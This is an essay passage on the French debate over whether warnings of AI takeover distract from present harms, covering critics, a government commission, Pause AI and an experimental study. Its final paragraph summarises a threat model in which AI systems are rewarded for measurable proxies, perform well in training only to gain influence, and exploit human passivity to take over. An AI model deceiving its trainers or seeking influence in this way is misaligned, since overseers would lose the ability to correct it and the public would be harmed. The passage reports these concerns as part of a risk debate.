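A main objection is that people with well-aligned AI could ask it whether they were losing influence and what to do about it, and would get excellent advice. They would also still have votes and property. If they lost control anyway, the cause would probably be misalignment or a small group seizing the AI, and both dangers are already familiar.

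The objection is good, but it underestimates competition. Every firm might understand that replacing its workers weakens the public and still do it, because holding back alone would mean bankruptcy. Governments can solve such problems with common rules, as they did when they agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But they would have to act while citizens still had enough influence to make them.

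### Do takeover warnings distract from present harms?

Many critics of AI in France think that talk of a takeover is a distraction. Besnier and colleagues (a philosopher, a mathematician and a journalist) wrote in the newspaper La Croix in May 2024 that debates about when machines will overtake people draw attention away from "dangers plus insidieux" (more insidious dangers). They feared that constant contact with machines would make people more like them, for example by leading people to simplify their language to suit digital interfaces. They called for a political debate free of science-fiction myths.

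Their concern about dependence is very close to Sauviat and David's, but one of their examples is weak. They wrote that satellite navigation causes atrophy over time in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in finding one's way. They cited three studies, but none followed drivers for years to see whether this happened.

The French journalist Thibault Prévost suspects a commercial motive, arguing in *Les prophètes de l'IA* (2024) that AI start-ups sell investors an imminent end of the world, with an AI so intelligent that it could save or destroy humanity. The researcher Laurence Devillers took a similar view in DirectIndustry's *The Talk About Superintelligence Is Just Big Tech Marketing* (2025). The more moderate essay in La Vie des idées accepts that digital technology may be dangerous but argues that the problem is badly posed, because an industrial revolution is arriving rather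 than a digital mind.

The opposing side thinks France has paid too little attention to catastrophe. The government's AI commission, led by the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, reported in March 2024 that it expected neither mass unemployment nor automatically faster growth. Critics objected that the report played down the most serious risks. Pause AI, a campaign with a French branch, wants an international halt to the training of the most powerful models. It denies that people must choose between worrying about catastrophe and worrying about other harms, and its list of dangers includes disinformation, discrimination, job losses and human extinction.

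Prévost's suspicion is reasonable when applied to companies, but a warning can be true even if the person giving it has something to sell. Sauviat's association, which worried about both superintelligence and unemployment, had no AI to sell. Financial interests can also encourage reassurance. The commission's members included Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral.

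Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about catastrophic AI risks distract people from present harms in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), using experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias or disinformation. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that the warnings distract the public. The experiments didn't measure how ministers divide their time or how foundations divide their money, which may be what the French critics care about most.

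Warnings of an AI takeover have become blunter. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), as El Louadi and Ben Romdhane summarize it, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that an AI that became too powerful would eventually destroy humanity. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, has long treated a takeover as a serious possibility. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), he warned that training rewards systems for what people can measure rather than for what they want, and that some systems might perform well in training only to gain influence. People who have stopped checking would be easier to fool, so the passivity that Sauviat and David describe could make the takeover Christiano fears more likely.
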